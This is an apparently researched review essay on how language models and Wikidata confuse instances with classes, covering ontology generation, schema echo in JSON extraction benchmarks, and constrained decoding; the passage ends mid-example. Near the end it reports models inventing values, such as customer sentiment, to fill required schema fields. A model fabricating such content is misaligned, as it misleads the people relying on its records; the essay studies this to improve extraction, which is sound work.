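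The least common type therefore consisted of confusing either instances or parts with subcategories. Confusing parts with subcategories happened very often when the topic was the body. Some of the examples come from earlier versions of the program, so Yale's appearance among them doesn't show that it got past the final checks.

The checks asked GPT-3.5 the following questions about each proposed subcategory:

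1. Is it a specific instance or a subcategory of the starting class?
2. Is it a part or a subcategory of the starting class?
3. Can it be considered a subcategory of the starting class?
4. Is it typically understood as a subcategory of the class that it was listed under?

If the starting class is university and the model answers "Instance" for Yale, the program leaves Yale out of the hierarchy. This avoids the false statement that Yale is a subclass of university, but the program can't record Yale as an instance because the hierarchy contains only subclass-of links.

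Funk and colleagues call the instance question "very effective" and the part question effective but less so. They judged the results by inspection and give no error rate for either. Across nine topics, the program kept 5,138 classes and rejected 2,299 candidates. Buildings had the highest rejection rate, with 624 rejected and 402 kept, possibly because many buildings have their own names. But the totals combine all four checks, so they don't show how many rejected candidates were instances, how many instances got through, or how many good classes the checks removed.

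The design may also have weakened the instance question. The program prompted GPT-3.5 to describe each item "considered as a subcategory", then included that description in the checks. The prompt for checking whether Yale was an instance would therefore have contained a description written on the assumption that it wasn't. The researchers added the descriptions to keep the model on topic, and did not compare the check with and without them.

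If an instance gets through, the program treats it like any other class. It queries the model for subcategories of Yale, and the model might plausibly list the university's schools or colleges. The program also places anything under "Ivy League university" under every broader class, without querying the model again. Funk and colleagues imposed this rule because GPT-3.5's answers were inconsistent. The model classified hospitals as healthcare facilities and healthcare facilities as commercial buildings, but not hospitals as commercial buildings.

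### The same confusion in Wikidata

People also confuse the instance-of and subclass-of relations, and Wikidata contains the largest record of their mistakes. Its properties for these two relations connect over 99 percent of its items.

In early 2016, Brasileiro and colleagues found 15,177 cases in Wikidata where a class was both an instance and a subclass of the same other class. Patel-Schneider and Doğan report that Dadalto and colleagues repeated the count in 2021 and found 2,035,434 cases, mostly in biology. Wikidata grew a great deal between the two counts, and part of the increase probably comes from automated imports. A program that uses the wrong relation when importing a catalogue of genes can repeat the mistake for every gene.

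Patel-Schneider and Doğan used a different test on data from June 2024. They inferred the order of each class (first-order for dog, second-order for species) from its links to classes whose order Wikidata states explicitly. A class with members can have only one order, but they inferred both first and second order for 2,386,595 classes, about 98 percent of all those inferred to be second-order.

Editors may have made fewer than 2.4 million separate mistakes, because a class takes its order from the classes above it, so one wrong link near the top of the hierarchy can affect everything below. In another test, the researchers found about 84 million pairs of classes with conflicting links. When they removed the pairs that would be resolved by fixing a related pair, 3.8 million remained.

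A few wrong links in the entries for individuals can also disrupt a very general class. Wikidata's class "human" should be first-order, since its members are people, not classes. But in June 2024, Wikidata listed several people as instances of themselves. Anything that has an instance is a class, so "human" appeared to contain classes and no longer qualified as first-order.

Software can find some of these errors if the database contains statements that rule them out. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* describes a case in which chemical element was a second-order class but also a subclass of concrete object, which is first-order. Under those links, the element mercury would be a concrete object, like a particular drop of mercury. Wikidata includes a statement that no class is both first-order and second-order, so a program could detect the conflict. Removing the link from chemical element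 to concrete object solved the problem, and mercury could then be a class whose instances are concrete objects.

### Why "company" can be both

An item with both kinds of link isn't necessarily wrong. Company is a good example:

Microsoft ∈ Company, Company ⊆ Organization, Company ∈ Type of organization

"Company" is a subclass of "organization" because every company is an organization. It is also an instance of "type of organization", a metaclass whose other members might include "charity" and "university". Microsoft is an instance of "company" and therefore an organization, but it is not a type of organization, just as Rex is a dog but not a species.

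If an editor mistakenly made *type of organization* a subclass of *organization*, then *company*, which is an instance of *type of organization*, would also become an instance of *organization*. A list of organizations would then include the class *company* alongside Microsoft. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found this pattern in Wikidata, where *personalization* was a subclass of *knowledge system* and also an instance of *specialty*, which was itself a subclass of *knowledge system*.

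A useful check therefore has to look at where the two links lead, not only whether an item has both. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, from November 2025, shows the effect of a stricter rule, under which an item with a subclass-of link may be an instance of the general item "class" but not of any more meaningful class. The rule would reject "company" because it is an instance of "type of organization".

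In each of five rounds, the researchers applied the rule to 100 random items from each of six subject areas. It flagged at least 40 percent of the items, and between 80 and nearly 100 percent in areas such as genetics and geography. These figures often overstate the error rate, because the rule also flags correct uses of metaclasses.

The researchers then looked for "clean" classes, which have exactly one subclass-of link, no instance-of link and at least one instance. Of 4.92 million classes, only 43,065 qualified. This definition also excludes classes that are correctly subclasses of two broader classes, such as violin concertos, which are both concertos and pieces for violin. The researchers acknowledge that their rules are very strict and that the result doesn't mean the rest of Wikidata is unreliable.

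Partly for this reason, they propose scoring items by risk instead of labelling them as errors. An item's risk rises if it has many links to broader classes, if those classes are far apart in the hierarchy, or if they are at very different depths. But the score counts instance-of and subclass-of links together. An item with two instance-of links gets the same points for its links as an item with one of each, so a high score doesn't identify class-instance confusion.

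### Do models learn the confusion from databases?

No study appears to have shown that language models inherit class-instance confusion from Wikidata or similar sources. Such inheritance is plausible, because a model trained on text that makes Yale a subclass of university could learn to repeat the error. But models and people could also make the same mistakes because "is a" is ambiguous, and a model would encounter that ambiguity in ordinary text even without training on a database.

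Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of a small model, one on Wikidata's statements as they stand and one on a corrected version. If the first copy made more errors on the corrected items, the database would be the cause. Finding that a model errs on the same items as Wikidata would be weaker evidence, because some items, such as Scrabble, are hard for anyone to classify.

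A model can also get a wrong link from its prompt rather than its training, if a program retrieves facts from Wikidata and includes them there. The November 2025 study suggests giving less weight to facts about high-risk items in such systems, but the researchers did not test whether this would improve the answers.

### Filling an ontology that already has classes

In *Large language models as oracles for instantiating ontologies with domain-specific knowledge*, Ciatto, Agiollo and colleagues (2024) wrote a set of food classes by hand and asked eight models for instances of each. The models sometimes gave classes instead, the reverse of the error Funk and colleagues saw when they asked for classes and sometimes got individuals. Ciatto and Agiollo's program also asked the models which ingredients belonged to each recipe, and whether to merge instances that looked like duplicates.

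The authors then checked the results by hand and settled disagreements by majority vote. One type of error was what they call a class-like individual, which means the same or nearly the same as its class. For example, a model asked for instances of meat might answer "meat". Another was a misplaced individual, which a model had put in a class that was wrong or too general.

| Model | Individuals added | Class-like | Misplaced | With any error |
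|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 511 | 13 (2.5%) | 37 (7.2%) | 8.6% |
| Nous Hermes | 1,121 | 28 (2.5%) | 59 (5.3%) | 11.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 735 | 19 (2.6%) | 40 (5.4%) | 12.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 665 | 21 (3.2%) | 84 (12.6%) | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,176 | 32 (2.7%) | 133 (11.3%) | 21.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 997 | 23 (2.3%) | 105 (10.5%) | 24.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 433 | 16 (3.7%) | 70 (16.2%) | 24.7% |
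| Mixtral | 841 | 22 (2.6%) | 94 (11.2%) | 27.1% |

The share of individuals with any error varied threefold across models, but the share of class-like individuals stayed between 2.3 and 3.7 percent. The counts are small, so the differences between models may be due to chance. When the researchers filled the same ontology using an older method and BERT, a 2018 language model, 97 of 1,086 individuals (8.9 percent) were class-like.

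These figures are the closest thing to a measured rate of class-instance confusion in a model's output, but they cover only the most obvious form of it. They also depend on the ontology's purpose, as the status of Scrabble does. The researchers wanted the ontology for a system that recommends meals, so they accepted apple as an individual. In an ontology for a warehouse that tracks crates of fruit, many of the answers they accepted would be errors.

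Misplacement is usually a different problem, in which the model correctly gives an individual but puts it in the wrong class. Nous Hermes, for example, put crocodile and alligator under food derived from poultry, partly because the hand-written classes had no obvious place for reptile meat. A less excusable error was Gemma's first suggestion for an edible mushroom, *Amanita muscaria*, which is poisonous. When the researchers asked about the mushroom separately, Gemma identified it as poisonous, so it had the information but did not use it when filling the class.

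### What ontology benchmarks measure

Several newer studies test how well models build or check ontologies, but their results don't include a rate for class-instance confusion.

Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues, in *Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models*, collected 82 rules from ontologies written by students, and the meaning each student intended. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 whether each rule matched its intended meaning. DeepSeek V3 did best, with an F1 score of 65.7 percent. GPT-4o was best at naming the type of mistake (68.0 percent), and Claude wrote correct rules most often when given the intended meaning (79.3 percent).

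The six types of mistake in this benchmark all concern restrictions on how members of one class relate to members of another. In one example, a student wants to express that at least three students attend each course, but attaches the rule to the class "student" instead of the class "course", so it means that each student attends at least three courses. This mistake confuses two classes, not a class and an instance. Identifying all six types perfectly would therefore not show that a model can avoid recording an individual university, such as Yale, as a kind of university.

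Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4, OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B draft ontologies about hospitals, music and theatre. They ran the drafts through OOPS!, a program that scans ontologies for common mistakes, and reported the mistakes it rates as critical. The most common of these was giving a property more than one domain or more than one range. A property's domain is the class of things that can have it, and its range is the class of its possible values. Suppose a draft gives the property "has address" two domains, hospital and patient, probably to allow either to have an address. In the Web Ontology Language, anything with the property belongs to both domains, so software would infer that every patient with an address is also a hospital.

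That error creates false instance-of relations, but not by mistaking an individual for a class. None of the critical mistakes that Lippolis and colleagues report covers that confusion. They also focused their evaluation on classes, properties and the rules that connect them, so they would have given little attention to individuals.

OntoURL, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that includes the seed-coat example, comes closer because it also covers instances. It contains 58,981 questions based on 40 ontologies, and the researchers used it to test 20 open models. In one task, the model chooses the class an instance belongs to. Qwen2.5 72B, the best model overall, answered 92.6 percent of these questions correctly. Its score fell to 77.5 percent when the correct class could only be inferred from other links in the ontology.

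The wrong options in these questions are other classes, such as a broader class or a sibling of the right one. A model that chooses one of them has put the instance in the wrong class, but it hasn't confused an instance with a class. Testing for that confusion would require a question with both "instance of" and "subclass of" as options for the relation between Yale and university.

Another OntoURL task asks models to write a class hierarchy, which gives them more freedom to make this mistake. The best score was 1.6 percent, and most models scored 0.1 percent. But models often failed to produce statements in a valid format, so the scores are weak evidence of which relations they would have chosen. Models trained specifically to build hierarchies did no better. One, trained on Wikipedia's categories, scored 0.1 percent on this task. On the instance questions that required inference, it scored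 53.4 percent, among the lowest of any model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specialized training had made it worse at other kinds of question.

In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) tried to change the class that Qwen3 4B and 8B assign to an item by copying in part of another item's internal representation. For example, they tried to make the model treat Amsterdam as an instance of country, as Australia is, while still placing it in the Netherlands. They could change the class, but could only partly preserve other information about the item.

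The experiments tested instance-of and subclass-of separately and did not examine whether the models confuse the two. They used only questions that the models had answered correctly before the intervention, which excludes the errors most relevant here.

There seems to be no published figure for how often current models confuse instances with classes. The best available rate is still the 2.3 to 3.7 percent from Ciatto and colleagues, which covers models released in 2023 and early 2024 and counts only answers that nearly repeat the class name. A more useful figure would come from repeating Funk and colleagues' requests for subcategories with a current model and having people label each answer as an instance or a class. The labellers would need to know what the ontology is for, or they would disagree about items like Scrabble.

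## Returning the schema instead of the data

When a prompt contains a schema, a model sometimes repeats the schema instead of returning data, as in the example of Rex's record. Sometimes it returns the right values but puts them inside the schema's keywords. Both are forms of schema echo, which some researchers call schema mirroring. Schema echo is easier to count than other kinds of class-instance confusion because software can recognize a returned schema without anyone deciding whether Scrabble, for example, is an instance.

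### One invoice and three replies

Suppose a program sends a model a scanned invoice with this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "$defs": {
    "Seller": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "name": {"type": "string"},
        "city": {"type": "string"}
      }
    }
  },
  "properties": {
    "invoice_number": {"type": "string"},
    "total": {"type": "number"},
    "seller": {"$ref": "#/$defs/Seller"}
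  }
}
```

The keyword `properties` introduces the list of fields. `$defs` holds definitions that the schema can use more than once, and `$ref` points to one of them, so the seller is an object with a name and a city. A correct reply has only the field names and their values:

```json
{"invoice_number": "A-17", "total": 240,
 "seller": {"name": "Hill Farm", "city": "Leeds"}}
```

A model that copies the schema might return the definitions of the fields:

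```json
{"invoice_number": {"type": "string"}, "total": {"type": "number"},
 "seller": {"$ref": "#/$defs/Seller"}}
```

Or it might find the right values and wrap them in the schema's outer layer:

```json
{"type": "object", "properties": {
  "invoice_number": "A-17", "total": 240,
  "seller": {"name": "Hill Farm", "city": "Leeds"}}}
```

The copied definitions contain no information about the invoice. A program that looks for `invoice_number` at the top level of the wrapped reply won't find it, even though the reply contains all the invoice data. The wrapped reply isn't a valid schema either, because JSON Schema requires every entry under `properties` to be a schema, and "A-17" is a string.

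A validator would reject the copied definitions, because the invoice number should be text, not an object. It would accept the wrapped reply, just as it would accept Rex's returned template, because this schema doesn't require any fields. If the developer adds a list of required fields, the validator will reject the wrapped reply too.

### Why a schema in the prompt invites copying

Many tools paste the schema into the prompt as text. The source code in LlamaIndex's *Pydantic* reference does this by default. LlamaIndex is a library for building applications on language models, and Pydantic is a Python library for defining data and generating schemas. Ollama, a program for running models, can enforce a schema while the model writes, but its guide *structured outputs* recommends putting the schema in the prompt as well. Users may not know the schema is there. In the forum post *Does the Structured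 Output Parser use LLM API schema field?*, a user of the automation tool n8n describes finding JSON Schema instructions at the end of a prompt after one of 10 to 15 runs failed.

The schema and the correct reply are both JSON objects, and they contain the same field names, usually in the same order. The model can therefore copy the field names from the schema, but it has to stop copying after each one to write a value. It also has to leave out the schema's outer layer, including the key "properties", an ordinary English word that could be mistaken for a heading above the invoice's details.

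Once a model starts to copy, it tends to continue. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) studied small chat models that repeat a prompt instead of answering it. For 128 prompts that had not set off this behaviour, they forced each reply to begin with the prompt's first few tokens (words or pieces of words). Google's Gemma 3n E4B repeated at least 40 percent of the prompt in 16.1 percent of replies with two forced tokens and in 39.9 percent with five. A JSON reply and a JSON schema both start with an opening brace, so the reply begins by matching the schema even when nothing is forced.

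Okulska and colleagues also switched off the 16 attention heads in each model that were most prone to copying. On prompts chosen because they tend to cause repetition, Gemma's repetition rate fell from 4.97 percent to zero, while switching off 16 random heads left it at 4.65 percent. The other five models nearly stopped repeating prompts. The researchers counted only replies that repeated a prompt from its beginning, and they did not test schemas. Their results therefore show that small models have a copying mechanism that could produce schema echo, but do not show that it does.

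### Schema echo on government forms

The most detailed measurements come from *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from IBM Research. The researchers collected fillable forms from US government sources, used a language model to write a schema for each one, and used software to fill the forms with invented names, dates and amounts. The software recorded where it put each value, so the researchers could score replies automatically. They estimate that about 1.5 percent of the reference answers are still wrong.

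The benchmark has 1,777 forms and 1,771 different schemas. Barzelay and colleagues tested 20 models and scored each field as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly after minor normalization. They set the models' interface to return JSON, but this didn't enforce the particular schema. In the standard prompt, they asked for an instance with extracted values, "not the schema itself".

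Schema echo was still common in some models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. In the affected models, 2 to 3 percent of replies were non-compliant when the schema was flat, meaning that it had no objects inside other objects. When the schema used `$defs`, 68 to 69 percent were. The two models that the researchers analyse most closely are Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 2B and the smaller InternVL3.5 1B, which scored as follows on images of the forms:

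| Fields extracted correctly | Qwen3-VL 2B | InternVL3.5 1B |
|---|---|---|
| All forms | 34.2% | 28.2% |
| Forms with flat schemas | 93.3% | 79.0% |
| Forms whose schemas use `$defs` | 27.4% | 22.3% |
| The same forms with the definitions written inline | 91.8% | 73.9% |
| Only forms where the reply was compliant | 91.5% | 72.7% |

The last row could overstate how well the model reads forms, because a model complies more often on flat schemas, whose forms may be easier to read. But the scores with inline definitions are almost the same, and they come from the forms where echo was worst. Qwen3-VL 2B could therefore read these forms well, and its overall score of 34.2 percent mostly reflects the format of its replies.

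Qwen3-VL 2B and InternVL3.5 1B usually failed in different ways. To turn a schema into data, a model has to remove the schema's outer layer and replace each field's definition with a value. Barzelay and colleagues show what these two models and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned for the same laboratory form. Gemini returned the correct data. Qwen returned the same values but kept the outer layer, `"type": "object"` and `"properties"`, around them. InternVL removed the outer layer but returned each field name with its type and description instead of a value.

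Qwen3-VL 2B also echoed the schema much more often when it received the form as an image. Its replies were non-compliant for 56 percent of forms given as images, compared with 17 percent of those given as text. The researchers don't explain the difference. One possibility is that with an image, the schema is nearly the only text in the prompt, so there is little else to copy.

Size alone doesn't determine which models are affected. InternVL3.5's score rose from 28.2 percent at 1 billion parameters to 85.6 percent at 2 billion, while Qwen3-VL scored 34.2 percent at 2 billion and 96.6 percent at 8 billion.

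### Inline definitions, templates and training

Writing the definitions inline has the best evidence of any fix. In the invoice schema, it means replacing the `$ref` under `seller` with the full definition of a seller and deleting `$defs`:

```json
"seller": {"type": "object", "properties": {
  "name": {"type": "string"}, "city": {"type": "string"}}}
```

The comparison changed only the schema and kept the models and forms the same. Qwen3-VL 2B gained 64 percentage points and InternVL3.5 1B gained 52. The result also rules out the simplest explanation of schema echo, which is that words such as "type" and "properties" cause it. The inline version also contains those words, and so do the flat schemas that caused almost no echo.

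Barzelay and colleagues conclude that `$defs` is the trigger, but their test can't separate the effect of the keyword from the effects of other changes. Inlining also removes the `$ref` pointers, which a model has to follow to find out what a field contains, and moves the list of fields closer to the start of the schema. The distinction hardly matters to developers. Pydantic and similar libraries produce `$defs` by default, so a developer who uses one with a small model may need to inline the definitions first. Inlining can't work when a definition refers to itself, as when a comment can have replies that are also comments, because writing it out in full would never end.

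A template is another way to describe the fields. It shows the object that the program wants, with the values left empty:

```json
{"invoice_number": "", "total": "", "seller": {"name": "", "city": ""}}
```

H2O.ai's h2oVL Mississippi models, which have 800 million and 2 billion parameters, received templates like this and showed no schema echo. This is weaker evidence than the inlining result, because no model in the study received both a template and a schema. A template may also hide the tendency to copy, because a model that copies an empty template returns an object with empty fields, which a benchmark would count as missing data rather than echo. The two models left 52 and 27 percent of fields empty. Barzelay and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since the models did better on the first fields than on the last, but copying part of the template could produce the same pattern.

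Training on extraction may help too. NuExtract 2.0 2B is a version of Qwen2-VL 2B that Numind trained further to extract data from documents. It showed no schema echo and scored 90.8 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the original model. But the researchers prompted NuExtract in its own format and Qwen2-VL with the standard schema prompt. The training probably accounts for much of the 81-point gain, but the comparison doesn't show how much. It does show that a model with 2 billion parameters can do the task reliably.

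Another option is to describe the fields in a language other than JSON. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) reports that smaller models produced better and more readable JSON when the prompt gave the schema as a TypeScript interface, which programmers use to describe data in code. The stated reason for trying this was that models have seen more code than schema files. The interface may also help because a model can't copy it and still reply in JSON. The paper does not measure schema echo, so its observation is only a reason to test the idea.

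Constrained decoding can prevent many format errors by blocking tokens that would break the schema. However, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that in small models it shifted errors to wrong values in replies that fit the schema.

### GPT-4o and newer commercial models

Schema echo also occurs in larger models. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 on questions about general knowledge and company finances. For each question, a model had to identify the people or things involved, gather facts about them, and write an answer. Each step had its own schema, which appeared only in the prompt. If a reply failed validation, the program returned the error message to the model and let it try again, up to three times.

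Verma's software labels a failed reply as schema mirroring if it meets two conditions:

1. The reply is a JSON object.
2. At least two of its top-level keys come from a list of 14 schema keywords, such as `properties`, `required`, `title` and `type`.

The software first sets aside replies that begin with a code fence (the marks that enclose code in formatted text) or with introductory prose.

The rule would catch both the wrapped invoice, whose top-level keys are `type` and `properties`, and a complete copy of the schema, so Verma's count combines the two forms of echo. It would miss the copied definitions in the invoice example, because their top-level keys are field names. But that kind of reply would normally cause a type error, and Verma found none in any of the failures, so the rule probably didn't miss any replies of this kind.

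Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, and the rule labelled 38 of the failures (3.4 percent) as schema mirroring. This share is a poor guide to any particular model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures, mostly by putting code fences around its JSON. GPT-4o produced 29 of the 38 cases, or 72.5 percent of its own 40 failures, and GPT-4o mini produced the other nine. The three GPT-5.6 models produced none in 1,096 attempts.

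GPT-4o mirrored the schema only on its first attempt at the third step, in 29 of 70 runs. This is the opposite of the VAREX pattern, because the schemas for the first two steps contain nested definitions and the schema for the third doesn't. `$defs` therefore can't have been the trigger for GPT-4o, and Verma doesn't identify what was.

GPT-4o corrected all 29 replies on its next attempt, after receiving the validation errors. Verma never had a model retry without seeing the errors, so the study can't show how much seeing them helped.

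It is unclear why GPT-4o mirrored a simple schema so often in one study when it did well in the other. On the flat forms in VAREX, it got 95.1 percent of fields right, so it can't have echoed many of those schemas. One difference is that Barzelay and colleagues explicitly told the model not to return the schema. Verma asked for JSON without code fences, prose or explanation, but did not mention returning the schema. The tasks and settings also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Researchers could test whether the instruction matters by running Verma's third step with and without it.

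### Warnings in standard prompts

Developers of software libraries have been writing such instructions for some time. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, includes a standard prompt with a small example schema for a field called `foo`. The prompt gives `{"foo": ["bar", "baz"]}` as a correct reply and describes `{"properties": {"foo": ["bar", "baz"]}}` as "not well-formatted". Qwen3-VL 2B made exactly this error on the laboratory form. An early version of the prompt, in the commit *pydantic/json parsing (#1722)*, seems to have had only a correct example, so the developers may have added the incorrect one after seeing models make the mistake. The warning is still in version 1.0, according to the reference page for LangChain's *PYDANTIC_FORMAT_INSTRUCTIONS*.

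LangChain's code also deletes the top-level `title` and `type` from the schema before adding it to the prompt. A comment in the code calls these fields extraneous, so the aim may only have been to shorten the prompt. Deleting them still leaves the model with fewer keywords to copy. LlamaIndex lets developers choose which top-level keys to leave out.

A warning isn't enough for every model. The affected models in VAREX were given a one-sentence warning and still failed on about two-thirds of schemas with `$defs`. LangChain's prompt shows the wrong reply next to the right one, but neither study tested whether an example works better.

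### Confusion or copying?

A model might return a schema because it fails to distinguish a description of an invoice from the invoice's data. Or it might be able to distinguish them but still produce the wrong format because it copies too much of the prompt.

Copying is a better explanation for wrapped replies. To write "A-17" next to `invoice_number`, a model has to treat the field as a place for this invoice's number, so it has already moved from the class to the instance, and only the outer layer of its reply is wrong. Qwen3-VL 2B also complied much more often when it received the text version of the same form, and a model that didn't understand what a schema was for should have trouble with both versions.

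The evidence is less clear for replies that contain only definitions, because they include no values that would show the model had understood the task. InternVL3.5 1B, which mostly failed in this way, still extracted 73.9 percent of fields correctly from the same forms when the definitions were inline, so it could tell schemas from data in at least some cases. It may have lost track of the difference when the schema became more complicated, which would be a real but temporary confusion of levels. GPT-4o similarly returned proper data in the first two steps and then mirrored the schema in the third.

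A returned schema counts as class-instance confusion whatever the cause, but the right fix depends on the cause. If the model copies too much, a developer can change the text available to copy, for example by inlining. If the model can't distinguish a schema from data, it probably needs further training.

Two experiments could help separate the explanations. Researchers could show Qwen3-VL 2B the three replies to the laboratory form and ask which one contains the data in the requested format. If it chose correctly but still wrapped its own replies, lack of understanding would be an unlikely cause. They could also switch off the model's copying heads, as Okulska and colleagues did with other models, while it reads forms whose schemas use `$defs`. If the wrapper disappeared and the values stayed, copying would be the cause. If the values disappeared too, the result could be hard to interpret,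 because a model also needs to copy to transfer an invoice number from a page to a field.

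## Enforcing a schema during generation

Constrained decoding lets a developer block most schema echo while the model is writing, instead of asking the model to avoid it. The engine, the software that blocks tokens, controls the form of a record but doesn't ensure that its values are true.

### One step of constrained decoding

The engine turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what text can come next at any point. It then repeats a loop, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out roughly as follows:

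1. Find the tokens that the grammar allows after the text written so far.
2. Run the model to get a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. Set the probability of every token outside the allowed set to zero.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Sample a token and add it to the text. Stop if it marks the end of the output.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, express the third and fourth steps as a formula:

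P_C(s) = P(s) × 1[s is allowed] / Z

P(s) is the model's own probability for token s, and the bracket equals 1 if the grammar allows s and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the schema for a dog's record has two fields, `name` and `breed`, and permits no others. The model has written the opening brace, and the schema in its prompt has made `"type"` the most probable next token. If each field name is a single token, the step looks like this:

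| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"type"` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| `"name"` | 0.24 | Yes | 0.80 |
| `"properties"` | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| `"breed"` | 0.06 | Yes | 0.20 |

Z is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, so the new probability of `"name"` is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. `"name"` is still four times as probable as `"breed"`.

### Closing the schema

The blocked token `"type"` would have started a schema echo. The engine could block it only because the schema permits no extra fields. In JSON Schema, a developer forbids extra fields by setting `additionalProperties` to `false`. The template for Rex's record doesn't have this setting, so an engine that followed the template exactly would accept `type` and `properties` as extra fields, and the model could still return the template.

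The invoice schema needs the setting at both levels. Closing the top level rules out the wrapped reply, which starts with `type`. Closing the seller object prevents the model from adding a `properties` layer there. The copied definitions fail even without the setting, since a text field's value can't start with the opening brace of `{"type": "string"}`. The developer should also make the fields required, since otherwise an empty object is a valid invoice.

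The engine must also enforce this particular schema. Some services have a weaker JSON mode that guarantees only valid JSON, so a model can still echo the schema, which is itself valid JSON. The small models that echoed schemas on government forms were running in a mode like this.

### Differences between engines

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. They recorded how often an engine accepted a schema and how often the output then matched it. Their easy schemas from GitHub have 10 to 30 fields, and their hard ones have 100 to 500.

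| Engine | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (schema in prompt only) | – | 65% | – | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 8% | 7% | under 1% | – |

The first five rows use Llama 3.2 1B, while the last two use OpenAI's and Google's own models and so aren't directly comparable with the others. OpenAI's and Google's engines rejected most schemas but nearly always produced valid output for the ones they accepted. Outlines failed mainly because it exceeded the 40-second time limits. The results are for versions from around January 2025, and later versions may support more schemas. The benchmark was released through the Guidance project, so its favourable results for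 Guidance aren't fully independent.

An engine can accept a schema and then allow output that the schema forbids, without the error message that a rejected schema produces. In the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, XGrammar did this at least once in 38 categories, Outlines in eight, Llamacpp in seven and Guidance in one. If an engine ignores `additionalProperties`, schema echo becomes possible again. A developer can check for this by setting `additionalProperties` to `false` in a small schema, asking the model for an extra field, and seeing whether the field appears.

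### Valid records with wrong values

Suppose a medical note says that an ambulance took a patient to "a regional hospital", and the schema has a required text field called `hospital_name`. The engine would accept any of these values:

- `"a regional hospital"`, which is a class where an instance belongs
- `"string"`, which is a fragment of the schema
- `"Northgate General Hospital"`, which the model has invented

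All three are strings, and the grammar contains no information about which hospitals exist or where the ambulance went. Constrained decoding therefore prevents schema echo in the structure of a record but allows class-instance confusion in its values.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often values are wrong in records that look right. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a reference answer. On 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, the models that followed the schema more than 97 percent of the time still got 17 to 25 percent of values wrong. (The paper's text puts the upper end at 31 percent, but in its results that figure belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which followed the schema only 85.8 percent of the time.) In one reply about a meeting, a model gave a product's target age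 as "25 to 35" when the transcript supported "15 to 35 years".

These are value errors of all kinds, and the benchmark doesn't separately count classes given in place of instances. Its strict scoring also marks "United States" wrong if the reference answer is "American", and marks a correct item wrong if it is in the wrong position in a list.

In the main tests, the schema was only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also enforced it during generation for three models on 115 meeting transcripts. The share of correct values rose from 23.7 to 27.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 19.0 to 21.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 18.0 to 17.3 percent for GPT-5.4. Some of the gain for the Gemini models probably came from fewer records breaking the schema, because those records scored zero on all their values.

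### Required fields that force an answer

If `hospital_name` is required and can't be null, the model has no correct way to record that the note doesn't name the hospital. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do in this position. One set of inputs consisted of social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, which the input didn't reveal. They answered in prose, in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" or null option for every field, or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often they invented a reaction:

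| Model | Prose | JSON with the option | JSON without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly, since it almost never invented a reaction when it had another option. Haiku and Opus did well without that option because they usually broke the format and explained in prose why they couldn't fill the fields. They could do this because the schema was only in the prompt, whereas constrained decoding would have blocked the explanation.

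Usman reran five of the open models with the schema enforced and a null option available, and they invented a reaction in all 200 trials. None used the option in any of the three fields that described the reaction, although two used it 12 times in a field for the level of controversy. A null option is therefore necessary for an honest record, but small models may not use it.

The second set of inputs consisted of support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled a required list of sentiments with an invented value 20 times out of 20. It described a customer as "frustrated" when the ticket showed only high priority and three earlier contacts. This is the same error as assuming that Maya the nurse is caring. It never invented a customer quotation, because the quotation field was free text and it could write "no quote available". The three Claude models invented nothing about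 these customers in any format, so a model's behaviour on one kind of record may not predict its behaviour on another.

Some instructions make the problem worse. When information for a required field is missing, the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of extraction from images, tells models to enter "#" in a text field and to choose the first option in a field with a fixed list. A program can easily detect "#". But if the options are hospitals, the record will name the first hospital on the list, with nothing to show that it is a placeholder.

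### Closed lists and separate fields

A developer who knows all the possible hospitals can replace free text with a closed list of identifiers, and give the class its own field:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "facility_type": {"enum": ["regional hospital", "clinic", "unknown"]},
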